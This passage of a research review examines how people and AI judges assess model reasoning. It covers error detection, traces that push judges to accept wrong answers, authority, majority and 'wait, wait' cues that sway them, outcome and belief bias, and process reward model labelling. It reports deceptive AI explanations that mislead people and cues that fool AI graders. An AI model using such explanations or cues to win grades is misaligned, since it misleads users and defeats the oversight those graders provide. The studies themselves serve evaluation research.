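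This design separates reasoning from outcome in two ways. The undamaged versions all have the same correct answer, so if readers wrongly object to some more often than others, the answer can't be the reason. The researchers also know which step they damaged, so they can ask readers to point to it. A reader who only thinks the answer looks wrong may flag the solution but can't reliably pick the faulty step.

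Fifty people recruited in university classes took part. In the error-finding task, each person saw one problem in all six formats, some of them damaged.

| Format | Damaged versions flagged | Right step identified | False alarms on undamaged versions | Chosen as most helpful overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 (96%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 6% |
| Step by step | 22 of 24 (92%) | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 26 (8%) | 22% |
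| Several attempts and a vote | 43 of 46 (93%) | 30 of 41 (73%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 23 of 24 (96%) | 12 of 21 (57%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 26% |
| Chain of subproblems | 24 of 26 (92%) | 19 of 21 (90%) | 5 of 24 (21%) | 22% |
| Reusable template | 26 of 27 (96%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 4 of 23 (17%) | 14% |

The figures for identifying the right step include only people who picked a step, and leave out those who said they couldn't tell.

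Readers flagged more than nine in ten damaged versions in every format, but their ability to locate the fault varied. With plain step-by-step reasoning, 21 of 22 found the right step, compared with 12 of 21 when the model first stated a plan. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few people. People also said they would rely most on step-by-step reasoning and found it easiest to understand.

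Lim and colleagues stress that people's preferences didn't match their performance. The results for the plan format support this. More people chose it as the most helpful than chose any other format, but 43% of those who picked a step in it picked the wrong one. The results for the subproblem format are more mixed. More participants named it than any other format as the best for locating errors, and they did locate 90% of them. Lim and colleagues object that it also produced the most false alarms, at 2.7 times the rate for step-by-step reasoning. But that ratio comes from five false alarms against two, in groups of about 25, and could easily be due to chance.

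The high detection rates probably overstate how well people spot errors. Participants knew they were looking for errors. They also worked through all six versions of the same problem, in random order, so they may have noticed when a number in one version didn't match another. Lim and colleagues also don't make clear whether the damaged versions still ended in the right answer. Readers who picked a step in a damaged version nearly always said the error affected the answer. If the final answers had changed, readers could have used them as a clue.

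Even though the solutions averaged fewer than four steps, people agreed only modestly about which step mattered most. How the model's steps depend on one another is a separate question.

### Changing the layout and the logic

A better layout should help if unstructured text is the obstacle. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested a layout in which a model divided its reasoning into self-contained steps, each with a stated goal, premises and partial result. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier steps it relied on. The final sample was 80 people, who each checked four solutions to school-level word problems, two right and two wrong. The solutions came from Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta. Some participants saw the new layout and others saw ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

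| Average | New layout | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (1–7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (1–7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Correct verdicts | 62% | 68% |

People rated the new layout significantly more useful and easier to use. It did not make their verdicts more accurate, and they were slightly less accurate than people who read ordinary reasoning. Only 13 of the 37 people with the new layout ever recognized a wrong solution, compared with 24 of the 43 who read ordinary reasoning, a difference that falls just short of statistical significance on a simple test. Schröppel suggests that length may be the reason, because self-contained steps have to repeat their context, which made the new traces about three times as long.

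Guessing would have been right half the time, so neither group did well, even though the problems need only school arithmetic. Lim and colleagues drew some of their problems from the same collection, yet their readers flagged almost every damaged solution. One likely reason for the difference is that Schröppel used the model's own mistakes. Llama 3.3 solves about 95% of these problems, so its remaining mistakes are likely to occur where the wording is tricky or the wrong reading is natural. A model that misreads a question at the start can reason consistently from there to a wrong answer, whereas a planted error sits in an otherwise sound solution and may clash with the steps around it. Tests with planted errors may therefore overstate how well people catch real ones.

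A layout can also help people understand reasoning without helping them check it, because someone can describe a strategy accurately and still miss an error in it. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) turned long traces into interactive diagrams with expandable summaries. In a study, 18 participants described the model's strategy more accurately and with less effort when they used the diagrams than when they read the raw text.

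The content of an explanation matters as well as its layout. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations* (2025), an experiment led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had people judge news headlines with an AI's help. When the AI misclassified a headline, adding a deceptive explanation misled people more than the verdict alone did. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. But people found explanations less credible when the stated reason didn't logically support the conclusion, and this weakened the deception. Readers' sensitivity to validity therefore gives them some protection against bad inferences, but much less against valid inferences from invented facts.

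### When reading helps

People who know a subject well are better at judging answers, but they may gain less from reading the reasoning. Palod and colleagues asked people before each problem whether they could solve it. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, 80% of verdicts were correct when they saw only the AI's answer, and 64% when they also saw the trace. Among those who thought they might solve it with more time, correct verdicts rose from 47% to 62% with the trace and to 64% with two-sided arguments. Among those who said they couldn't solve it, correct verdicts rose from 47% to 59% with the trace and to 57% with two-sided arguments. The groups were small even before they were split this way, and people rated their own knowledge, so the apparent harm to the knowledgeable may be chance. The pattern still makes sense, because an explanation can fill gaps for someone who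 half understands the subject but is of little use to someone who can compare the AI's answer with one they already know.

People who have already formed their own answer can also test the AI's reasoning against it. Fernandes and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, having assistants ask users what they think before showing any reasoning. This might lead more people to form their own answer first, as a minority already did.

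Reading also helps more when the steps are easy to check. Lim and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations helped only when people could use them to verify the answer, and people did so only when it took little effort. Someone who stopped studying mathematics after high school can easily check a short chain of arithmetic but not a page of calculus, even if every line is correct. Schröppel's layout made each step easier to check in isolation but gave people three times as much to read, which may have cancelled out the benefit.

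Arguments for and against an answer can help readers by showing them what is worth checking. Palod and colleagues compare these arguments to peer review, in which a referee sets out a paper's strengths and weaknesses and an editor decides. In their example, the AI has evaluated an integral correctly. The arguments for its answer go through the calculation. The arguments against it list mistakes a solver could have made, such as getting −1 instead of 1, but don't identify any that the AI did make. A careful reader can see that the case against the answer is weak. If the answer had been wrong, the arguments against it could have named the actual mistake, provided the model writing them could find it. When the model can't, readers get vague worries about right and wrong answers alike, which would make them more suspicious in general without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

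Whether opposing arguments are better than a full trace also depends on how often the AI is right. The two formats tied in the experiment because half the answers were wrong. Assuming people still accepted right and wrong answers at the rates seen in the experiment, trace readers would judge about 70% of answers correctly and readers of opposing arguments about 65% if the AI was right 80% of the time, but 51% and 56% if it was right only 20% of the time. Based on these rough estimates, opposing arguments are worth providing mainly when the AI is often wrong, or when accepting a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one.

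## How AI judges are swayed or helped by the reasoning they are shown

AI judges, the language models that grade other models' work, read far more reasoning traces than people do. Developers use the judges' grades to compare models and to reward them in training. A trace can inform or mislead an AI judge, as it can a human reader.

The usual experiment has a judge grade each answer twice, first without the reasoning trace and then with it. Because the answer stays the same, any change in the verdict comes from the trace, apart from some randomness in the judge's output. This measures how the trace affects verdicts on correctness, not how well the judge grades the reasoning itself.

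### Ten judges, with and without the trace

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Minzhu Tu, Shiyu Ni and Keping Bi ran this experiment on answers from three sizes of Alibaba's open model Qwen3 and from the larger DeepSeek-V3.1. They took 500 questions each from Natural Questions (single facts), HotpotQA (answers that combine several facts), GSM8K (school-level word problems) and MATH500 (competition mathematics).

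Ten models served as judges. The researchers class GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 as strong and the other seven, all smaller, as weak. Each judge had to reply, without any reasoning of its own, "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if not. "Uncertain" counted as a rejection, so a judge lost marks for doubting a right answer even if it didn't think the answer was wrong.

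The paper gives each kind of error as a share of all answers, which hides how often judges accepted wrong ones. Only 23.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers to Natural Questions were right. When the same model judged them without traces, wrong answers that it accepted made up 38.2% of the total. Since 76.8% of the answers were wrong, its false acceptance rate was 38.2 / 76.8, or about 50%. Converting the other figures in the same way gives this picture for six of the ten judges:

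| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, no trace | Wrong answers accepted, with trace | Right answers rejected, no trace | Right answers rejected, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 92% | 10% | 3% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

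All seven weak judges accepted more wrong answers when they saw the reasoning traces. With them, Qwen3-8B accepted nearly every answer, and the gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers shrank from 35 points to 10.

Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can use a trace as evidence, but their figures support this less well than they seem to. Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts matched the truth 75.8% of the time without traces and 84.0% with them. However, about three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so a judge could raise its score just by rejecting more answers, and one that rejected every answer would have scored 76.8%. With traces, Claude accepted far fewer wrong answers but also far fewer right ones, and the gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers narrowed from 62 points to 48. If half the answers had been right, the same acceptance rates would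 have meant that traces lowered its score from 81% to 74%.

DeepSeek-V3.1 is a better example of a judge that traces helped, because its gap widened from 46 points to 52. On HotpotQA, though, it rejected 68% of Qwen3-8B's right answers after reading the traces, up from 38% without them.

### Why high agreement can mean little

GSM8K has the opposite problem, because 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored 94%. As a judge, Qwen3-8B judged 75.2% of the answers correctly without traces and 94.6% with them, but with traces it accepted 99% of the answers. Of the 30 wrong answers among the 500, it accepted 12 without traces and 26 with them.

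On MATH500, the effect of showing judges reasoning traces depended on the mix of right and wrong answers. On the full set, where 84.8% of the answers were right, traces raised Qwen3-8B's agreement slightly, from 85.0% to 86.6%. On a balanced set that Tu and colleagues built with 70 right and 70 wrong answers, traces lowered its agreement from 67.9% to 57.9% and raised its false acceptance rate from 53% to 84%. Traces helped another weak judge, Llama 3.1 8B, on the balanced set, raising its agreement from 52.9% to 63.6%.

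### Traces from a stronger model

The strong judges were no longer cautious when the answers came from DeepSeek-V3.1, which got 46.4% of the Natural Questions right. GPT-4o accepted 17% of DeepSeek's wrong answers without the reasoning traces and 87% with them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 12% to 63% with the traces, and the share of right answers rejected rose from 8% to 22%. The verdicts of all six judges in this test matched the truth much less often when they were shown the traces.

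These judges had mostly recognised the wrong answers when shown only the answers, so the traces must have led them to change correct verdicts. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's traces are plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong, though they didn't test this directly. They give an example from Qwen3-8B of a trace that can mislead in the same way. Asked who the girl is in Green Day's video for "21 Guns", the model names the wrong woman, and the rest of its trace is consistent with that mistake, describing her as a fan with a connection to the band.

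### Disturbing the fluency and the facts

To find out what judges respond to in a trace, the same researchers inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, into Qwen3-8B's traces for Natural Questions. This was meant to break up the flow without adding errors. They then made some or all of the statements false, for example by giving the orbit as 100 days.

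| Judge | Answers accepted, original trace | With true statements at the start | With true statements at the end | With false statements at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 61.0% | 86.0% | 47.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 92.8% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.6% | 18.4% | 39.2% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 24.4% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

True statements at the start of the trace made every judge in the table accept fewer answers. They had less effect at the end, perhaps because the judge had already read a coherent argument. False statements usually lowered acceptance further, but acceptance didn't fall steadily as their number increased.

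Tu and colleagues infer that both fluency and factual accuracy drive verdicts. "Fluency" is a loose term here, because each inserted sentence reads well but is irrelevant. They also report only how many answers each judge accepted, so a drop could reflect better judgment or blanket suspicion. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it looks like suspicion. In this set, 44.8% of the answers were right. With the original traces, DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 24.4% of all answers, so it was already rejecting at least 45% of the right ones. With irrelevant facts added at the start, it accepted only 1% of all answers, so it must have rejected at least 97% of the right ones.

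### More recent judges

A trace and its answer normally come from the same model, so comparing different models' traces also means comparing different answers. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, avoided this by keeping the answers the same and changing only the explanations. They gave 14 judges questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models see things that aren't there. The main set had 96 wrong answers and 84 right ones, all from GPT-5.4 mini.

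Without an explanation, the judges on average accepted 58% of wrong answers and 77% of right ones. When they were shown the step-by-step reasoning that GPT-5.4 mini had written alongside its answer, those rates rose to 71% and 88%. The explanations mainly made the judges more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, showed no clear change, and overall accuracy fell by less than two points.

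The explanations worked without being especially persuasive, but they had to fit the question. A plain justification written after the answer worked about as well as the original reasoning, and so did arguments built on 41 rhetorical techniques, including threats. Generic filler made judges slightly stricter, and reasoning borrowed from a different question raised the share of right answers they rejected by 31 percentage points. This matches the effect of the stray facts in the earlier experiment.

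Explanations affected the more recent commercial models differently. GPT-5.4 rejected 35% of wrong answers when they were shown alone and 27% when they came with step-by-step reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro's judgments hardly changed. With explanations, GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and rejected 34% of wrong answers instead of 28%. On a second set of questions, however, explanations made Luna more lenient too. A newer model may be less easily misled, but these results give no reason to assume so without testing it on the task in question.

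### Length, authority and the majority

The judges in Tu and colleagues' experiment had to answer immediately. Reasoning first seems likely to help a judge resist superficial cues, and three studies from 2025 bear on this.

The simplest comparison uses one model with its reasoning switched on or off. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, did this with small Qwen3 models that had to pick the better of two responses. They then added a cue and counted how often the verdict stayed the same. For the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the results were:

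| Added cue | Verdict unchanged, no reasoning | Verdict unchanged, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Padding that makes the worse response longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |
| A claim that 90% of people prefer one response | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| A claim about who wrote a response, such as a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| An irrelevant sentence, such as one about volunteering at an animal shelter | 89.2% | 93.8% |

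Reasoning helped in every case. In the last row, the animal shelter changed about 11% of verdicts without reasoning and 6% with it. The majority claim changed only two or three percentage points more, with or without reasoning, so most of the apparent resistance to social pressure is probably general steadiness. The improvement on length is larger. Reasoning also raised accuracy on the benchmark's reasoning questions from 77% to 96%, though the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below chance on the harder chat questions in both modes.

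*Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found much larger effects from a false claim that most people favoured the wrong option. On one set of response pairs labelled by human preference, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 73% to 37%. The researchers say that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to such claims, but DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, fell from 70% to 25% on the same pairs and lost more accuracy than R1 on all four preference sets. GPT-4o, which also doesn't reason first, lost the least of all the models.

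On factual questions, the majority claim lowered the five models' scores by an average of four points at most. The contrast makes some sense, because a claim about what most people prefer is relevant evidence when the task is to predict which response people prefer, even though the claim was false here. It is much weaker evidence about the answer to a chemistry question.

False authority, an invented expert endorsement of the wrong option, had the opposite pattern. It did little harm on the preference sets but lowered accuracy on the factual ones by 11 to 17 points on average. R1 lost only 3 points in mathematics, where it was nearly always right, but 17 in history. Reasoning seems to protect a judge best where the judge can work out the answer itself.

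Wang and colleagues also found that the DeepSeek models were more likely to choose the second of two responses when the words "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" were inserted between them. The researchers suggest that training on traces has taught these models to expect a better answer after apparent reflection. If so, a phrase that makes reasoning look careful can sway an AI judge much as a pause sways people. However, DeepSeek-V3 had the same weakness.

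Other judges seem not to reward answers for looking thoughtful. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, score single answers from 1 to 10. Longer answers and answers with visible step-by-step reasoning usually scored slightly below the originals. False or irrelevant references to authority cut GPT-4o's average score from 9.12 to 3.94.

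These results are less reassuring than they look, because the researchers started from 50 answers that already scored near the top of the scale, which left almost no room for a cue to raise a score. The figure of 3.94 is also hard to reconcile with their procedure, which kept an altered answer only if a GPT-4o judge scored it about 9 or higher.

A judge that reasons before grading may still not have checked anything. In *C2-Faith* (2026), when OpenAI's o4-mini wrongly accepted an altered step, its reasoning tended to approve the step without explaining why, using phrases such as "directly follows".

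### Does grading a solution require being able to solve the problem?

Tu and colleagues argue that grading reasoning takes more ability than grading an answer, because the judge has to verify each step, catch subtle logical errors and check the facts. The common reply is that checking is easier than solving. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, for example, but checking them only requires multiplying them together.

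Both claims can be true because the first compares checking the steps with checking the answer, and the second compares checking the answer with finding it. When the task is to factor a number, a judge can confirm the answer by multiplying the factors, without reading how the solver found them. Many questions have no such easy check. For example, a judge that doesn't know who appears in a music video can't find out from a trace that merely asserts a name.

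*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence. It tested 15 models as both solvers and judges on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in everyday language. The judges saw full solutions and reasoned before giving a verdict. On average, models that were better at solving were also better at judging.

The link between a model's solving ability and its judging accuracy depended on how hard the problems were. On problems of medium difficulty, judging accuracy rose almost linearly with solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, which the models solved in 10% to 30% of attempts, judging accuracy levelled off at about 65% even for the better solvers, compared with 50% for guessing. This gives some support to the view that checking is easier than solving. On hard problems in everyday language, the judges did worse than guessing.

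Judges also tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, even when shown a complete solution. Their own mistakes could therefore lead them to reject correct solutions. In the hard set, 39.1% of the wrongly rejected solutions had failed a comparison in which the judge's own working contained a mistake. A judge that works this way checks the final answer against its own more than it follows the reasoning.

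AI judges caught fewer wrong answers when stronger models wrote them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematics solutions by the small Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models make more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger ones tend to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Judges therefore have fewer signs of error to notice as models improve.

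A model can also misjudge responses to a problem it is able to solve. In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models choose the better of two responses to questions the models could answer correctly themselves. The models chose wrongly 14.9% to 35.2% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. They seem to be worse at solving problems when their task is to judge. When the researchers supplied the correct answer, every model's accuracy rose to about 95%, which suggests that the main obstacle was not knowing the answer. But a judge that has the answer can just compare it with the last line of each response, and may overlook flawed steps before it.

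The image questions show the same gap between solving and judging. The judges in Cai and colleagues' study answered a set of easy questions correctly 93% of the time, but persuasive explanations still lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

Making judges use what they know helps to some extent. Sun and colleagues trained a small model to solve each problem before judging, and rewarded it for both the solution and the verdict. Its average judging accuracy rose from 67.0% to 72.7%. This training narrowed the gap between solving and judging more than twice as much as rewarding only correct verdicts did. Cai and colleagues told judges to answer the question first, which raised their rejection of persuasively explained wrong answers by 13%. An instruction to judge conservatively raised it by 25%, but the benefit varied widely, and one model became slightly worse.

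Statistical corrections can't fully make up for a weak judge. In one approach, people check a small sample of answers, measure the judge's errors on it and adjust the rest of its verdicts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, no such correction can reduce the number of verified answers needed by more than half. This limit applies to any developer whose new model is more accurate than every available judge.

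## How knowing the answer changes the grade given to the reasoning

Like an AI judge that has the correct answer, a person who knows how a decision turned out can grade the decision without following the reasoning behind it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how knowing the outcome affects people's judgments.

### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate the quality of the thinking behind medical decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a bypass operation would relieve a 55-year-old man's chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies.

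The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all pairs of cases that differed only in outcome, the successful version scored 0.70 higher. Each student rated both versions, and many remembered their first rating and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller than it is. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom rated only one version, and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

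Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, yet those seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated the successes higher.

Because readers might suspect that the physician knew more than the description revealed, Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with simple gambles, telling people that a fair roulette wheel would decide the result. In one case, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200 instead, they rated that decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

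In the last experiment, knowing the outcome pushed people's judgments in the wrong direction. A student drew a card from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, won or lost, and then switched to an ordinary deck that was half red. Switching made more sense after a loss, because the loss suggested that the first deck was a bad one. But people judged the student by the results. When the student won with both decks, 13 people became more willing to let the student choose for them and 1 became less willing. When the student lost with both, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

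### Hindsight bias

Knowing the outcome can also change how predictable an event seems. In his 1975 experiments, Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar events, such as an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. *Hindsight bias*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes how five groups estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Four of the groups first read that one of these had happened, with a different outcome for each group, and then had to say what they would have predicted without knowing it.

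People who had read about an ending rated it as more probable than people who had not. MediaCat's trade-press article *I knew it all along* puts the average increase at about 11%, but it describes the measure loosely.

Attempts to repeat this famous experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's replication database entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of Fischhoff's work, with 890 people in its first study, and two failed ones, one of them from 2025.

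Hindsight bias could produce outcome bias, because a decision looks worse if its bad result seems to have been likely all along. But it can't easily explain outcome bias in the gambles, where people knew the exact odds. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch also report in *Looking back on the London Olympics* that the two effects are independent. If an AI gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, a grader may therefore make both mistakes, thinking the forecast was obviously too high and marking down the reasoning because of the result.

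### Belief bias

Believing a conclusion is enough to influence how an observer grades the reasoning behind it, even if no one has told them the answer. For example, someone could argue that all birds lay eggs and penguins lay eggs, so penguins are birds. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, which becomes obvious when penguins are replaced with crocodiles.

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave people short arguments of this general kind and asked whether the conclusions followed. Some conclusions were believable and others weren't, and each sort appeared in both valid and invalid arguments. Futility Closet's *Logic and Belief* (2015) gives these acceptance rates:

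| | Valid argument | Invalid argument |
|---|---|---|
| Believable conclusion | 92% | 92% |
| Unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 8% |

People showed no ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusions were believable, but they accepted valid arguments 38 percentage points more often than invalid ones when the conclusions were unbelievable. These figures probably come from only one of the three experiments, because they show a much larger effect of belief than of logic, while Evans and colleagues describe the two effects as equally substantial overall. All three experiments found that belief mattered more when the argument was invalid.

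One explanation is that people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they don't believe it. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call this selective scrutiny in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. The people in the original experiments thought aloud, and *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task* notes that those who started from the conclusion were more influenced by belief and reasoned less well than those who started from the premises. If graders of AI reasoning behave the same way, they will mostly miss flawed reasoning that leads to a right answer, because a right answer gives them no reason to check the logic.

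### When the outcome is fair evidence

Outcomes are sometimes legitimate evidence about reasoning. Baron and Hershey accept this themselves. If a physician knew things about a patient that the observer doesn't, a death is some evidence that the physician had reason to expect one. They add that it is reasonable to set up an inquiry after a space shuttle accident and not after a successful flight. Outcomes can also teach people about the odds. Fischhoff and Beyth describe drawing two red and two blue balls from an urn with an unknown mix, returning each ball after drawing it. If the fifth ball is blue, the estimated chance of blue should rise above 50%. (It rises to 57% if every mix was equally likely at the start.)

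The defence fails when the observer knows everything relevant that the decider knew, as in the roulette gambles. Observers of AI reasoning often have the full trace, but the defence may still apply because they may be unable to check it. The trace may rest on a fact they can't look up or a page of algebra they can't follow.

The 100 decisions from the start of this report show how much weight the outcome then deserves. If a reader classifies reasoning correctly 80% of the time, whatever the outcome, a piece they call good has an 80% chance of being good. Learning that the outcome was wrong lowers that chance to 57%, and learning that it was right raises it to 89%. For a reader who is correct 99% of the time, a wrong outcome lowers the chance only from 99% to 97%. So the more accurately a reader can check the reasoning, the less the outcome should change their judgment.

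### Sound and broken reasoning with the same answer

Researchers call it fallacy oversight when an AI judge ignores bad reasoning because the final answer is right. CALM, a 2025 collection of tests for biases in AI judges, includes a test for it. A judge compares two responses that both have the right answer, one of them clearer and more coherent. A model then rewrites the clearer response so that its reasoning is nonsense but its answer stays the same. The judge should now prefer the other response, but it can't tell that by comparing the answers, since both are right.

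*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, October 2026) applied this test to 500 questions in mathematics and science. It counted a judge as overlooking the flaw if its verdict stayed the same, then subtracted an allowance for chance. By this measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked 35% of the flaws, and the five models from 2026 overlooked between 2% and 10%. Eight "typed decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing any text, overlooked between 1% and 12%.

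Even these figures are probably too high. A judge that preferred the second response all along ought to keep its verdict when the first one turns into nonsense, but the measure counts this as an oversight. The judges' original preferences on questions from the same set allow a rough correction:

| Judge | Verdict unchanged | Preferred the second response originally | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
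| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38% | 14% | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 3% | 1% | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8% | 6% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5% | 3% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 4% | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7% | 3% | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3% | 2% | 1 |

On this estimate, broken reasoning almost never misleads most current judges. However, the test is very easy. In one example, the broken response calculates the price of a pen using unicorn horns and the square root of a dragon's scale. Real flawed traces look much more like sound ones. The test also never changes the final answer, so it can't show whether a judge would grade the same flawed steps more harshly if they led to a wrong answer.

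### How step labels absorb the answer

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution, so it should depend less on the answer than an ordinary judge does, but its training labels can undo this advantage. Human labels are expensive, so many developers have a model complete the solution several times from a given step, and estimate whether that step is correct from how often the model reaches the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found several problems with this method while building such models at Alibaba.

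Suppose the task is to add up the first ten odd numbers, and the first step wrongly says that they run from 1 to 21, when the tenth is 19. A model completes the solution from that step eight times. One completion adds up the odd numbers from 1 to 21 and gets 121. The other seven ignore the list, use the rule that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², and get the correct answer, 100. A "soft" label is the share of completions that succeed, so the false step gets 7/8, or 0.875. A "hard" label, as Zhang and colleagues define it, counts a step as correct if even one completion succeeds, so the false step gets full marks.

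If each completion has a chance *p* of reaching the right answer, the chance that a step gets a hard label of "correct" is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁸

If a step passes when at least one of eight completions succeeds, a false step from which the model recovers only a quarter of the time will pass 90% of the time. But on a problem so hard that only 5% of completions succeed, a sound step will fail 66% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues required more of the eight completions to succeed, the resulting models became worse at both choosing answers and finding errors.

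Zhang and colleagues explain that these labels measure how likely a solution is to reach the right answer, not whether the current step is correct. At the last step, the answer is already written, so the label depends only on whether that answer is right.

### Choosing graders by final accuracy

Developers often test a process reward model by having it choose the best of several solutions and then checking whether the chosen answer is right. This rewards a grader for favouring right answers, even when the steps behind them are flawed. Zhang and colleagues compared models trained on three kinds of step labels, using both this test and one in which the model had to find the first faulty step or report that there was none:

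| Source of labels | Solutions used in training | Right answers when choosing from eight | Error-finding score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The models rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The differences in the third column are small, and none of these models beat a simple majority vote among the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. The differences in error-finding are much larger. A developer who looked only at final accuracy would pick the model that is worst at finding errors. The comparison with human labels is imperfect because people had labelled a different set of solutions, but the other two models were trained on the same set as each other.

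The most direct evidence comes from 521 solutions, across the four sets of problems, that had right answers but at least one faulty step. A model trained on an older public set of completion-based labels found the error in about 4% of these solutions, and one trained on human labels found it in about 33%. Seven process reward models from other developers found it in between 10% and 21%.

Some of these models also seem to grade mainly the answer. A solution's overall score is usually the product of its step scores or the lowest of them, so one low score can decide the result. Four of the public models gave the final step, which normally contains the answer, the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. Final steps can contain real mistakes, so this isn't proof by itself, but the proportion was much lower for the models Zhang and colleagues eventually released.

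To build the two released models, the researchers kept a training solution only if the completions and an AI judge agreed on where the error was. About 40% of the data passed this filter in an early trial. On 521 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error, the smaller model found the error in about 56% and the larger in about 66%.

### Giving graders the correct answer

*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested in a pilot study whether graders find more errors when they have the correct answer. Four models looked for faulty steps in 600 solutions, once with the correct answer in the prompt and once without it. Step accuracy is the share of steps that a model classifies correctly as sound or faulty, and first-error accuracy is how often it finds the first faulty step.

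| Grader | Step accuracy, with answer | Without | First-error accuracy, with answer | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 81% | 81% | 67% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68% | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83% | 82% | 59% | 58% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 80% | 79% | 63% | 64% |

The answer made almost no difference. Ling and colleagues compared the two conditions for each model on each of three types of error, and 11 of the 12 comparisons showed no significant difference. The exception was a negligible improvement (d = 0.05).

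Knowing the answer helped the judges in Sun and colleagues' study far more, but they only had to choose the better of two responses. A judge who has to find the faulty step must still read the steps. Many of the errors in Ling and colleagues' test, such as redundant steps, can also leave the final answer unchanged, so knowing the answer does little to help find them.

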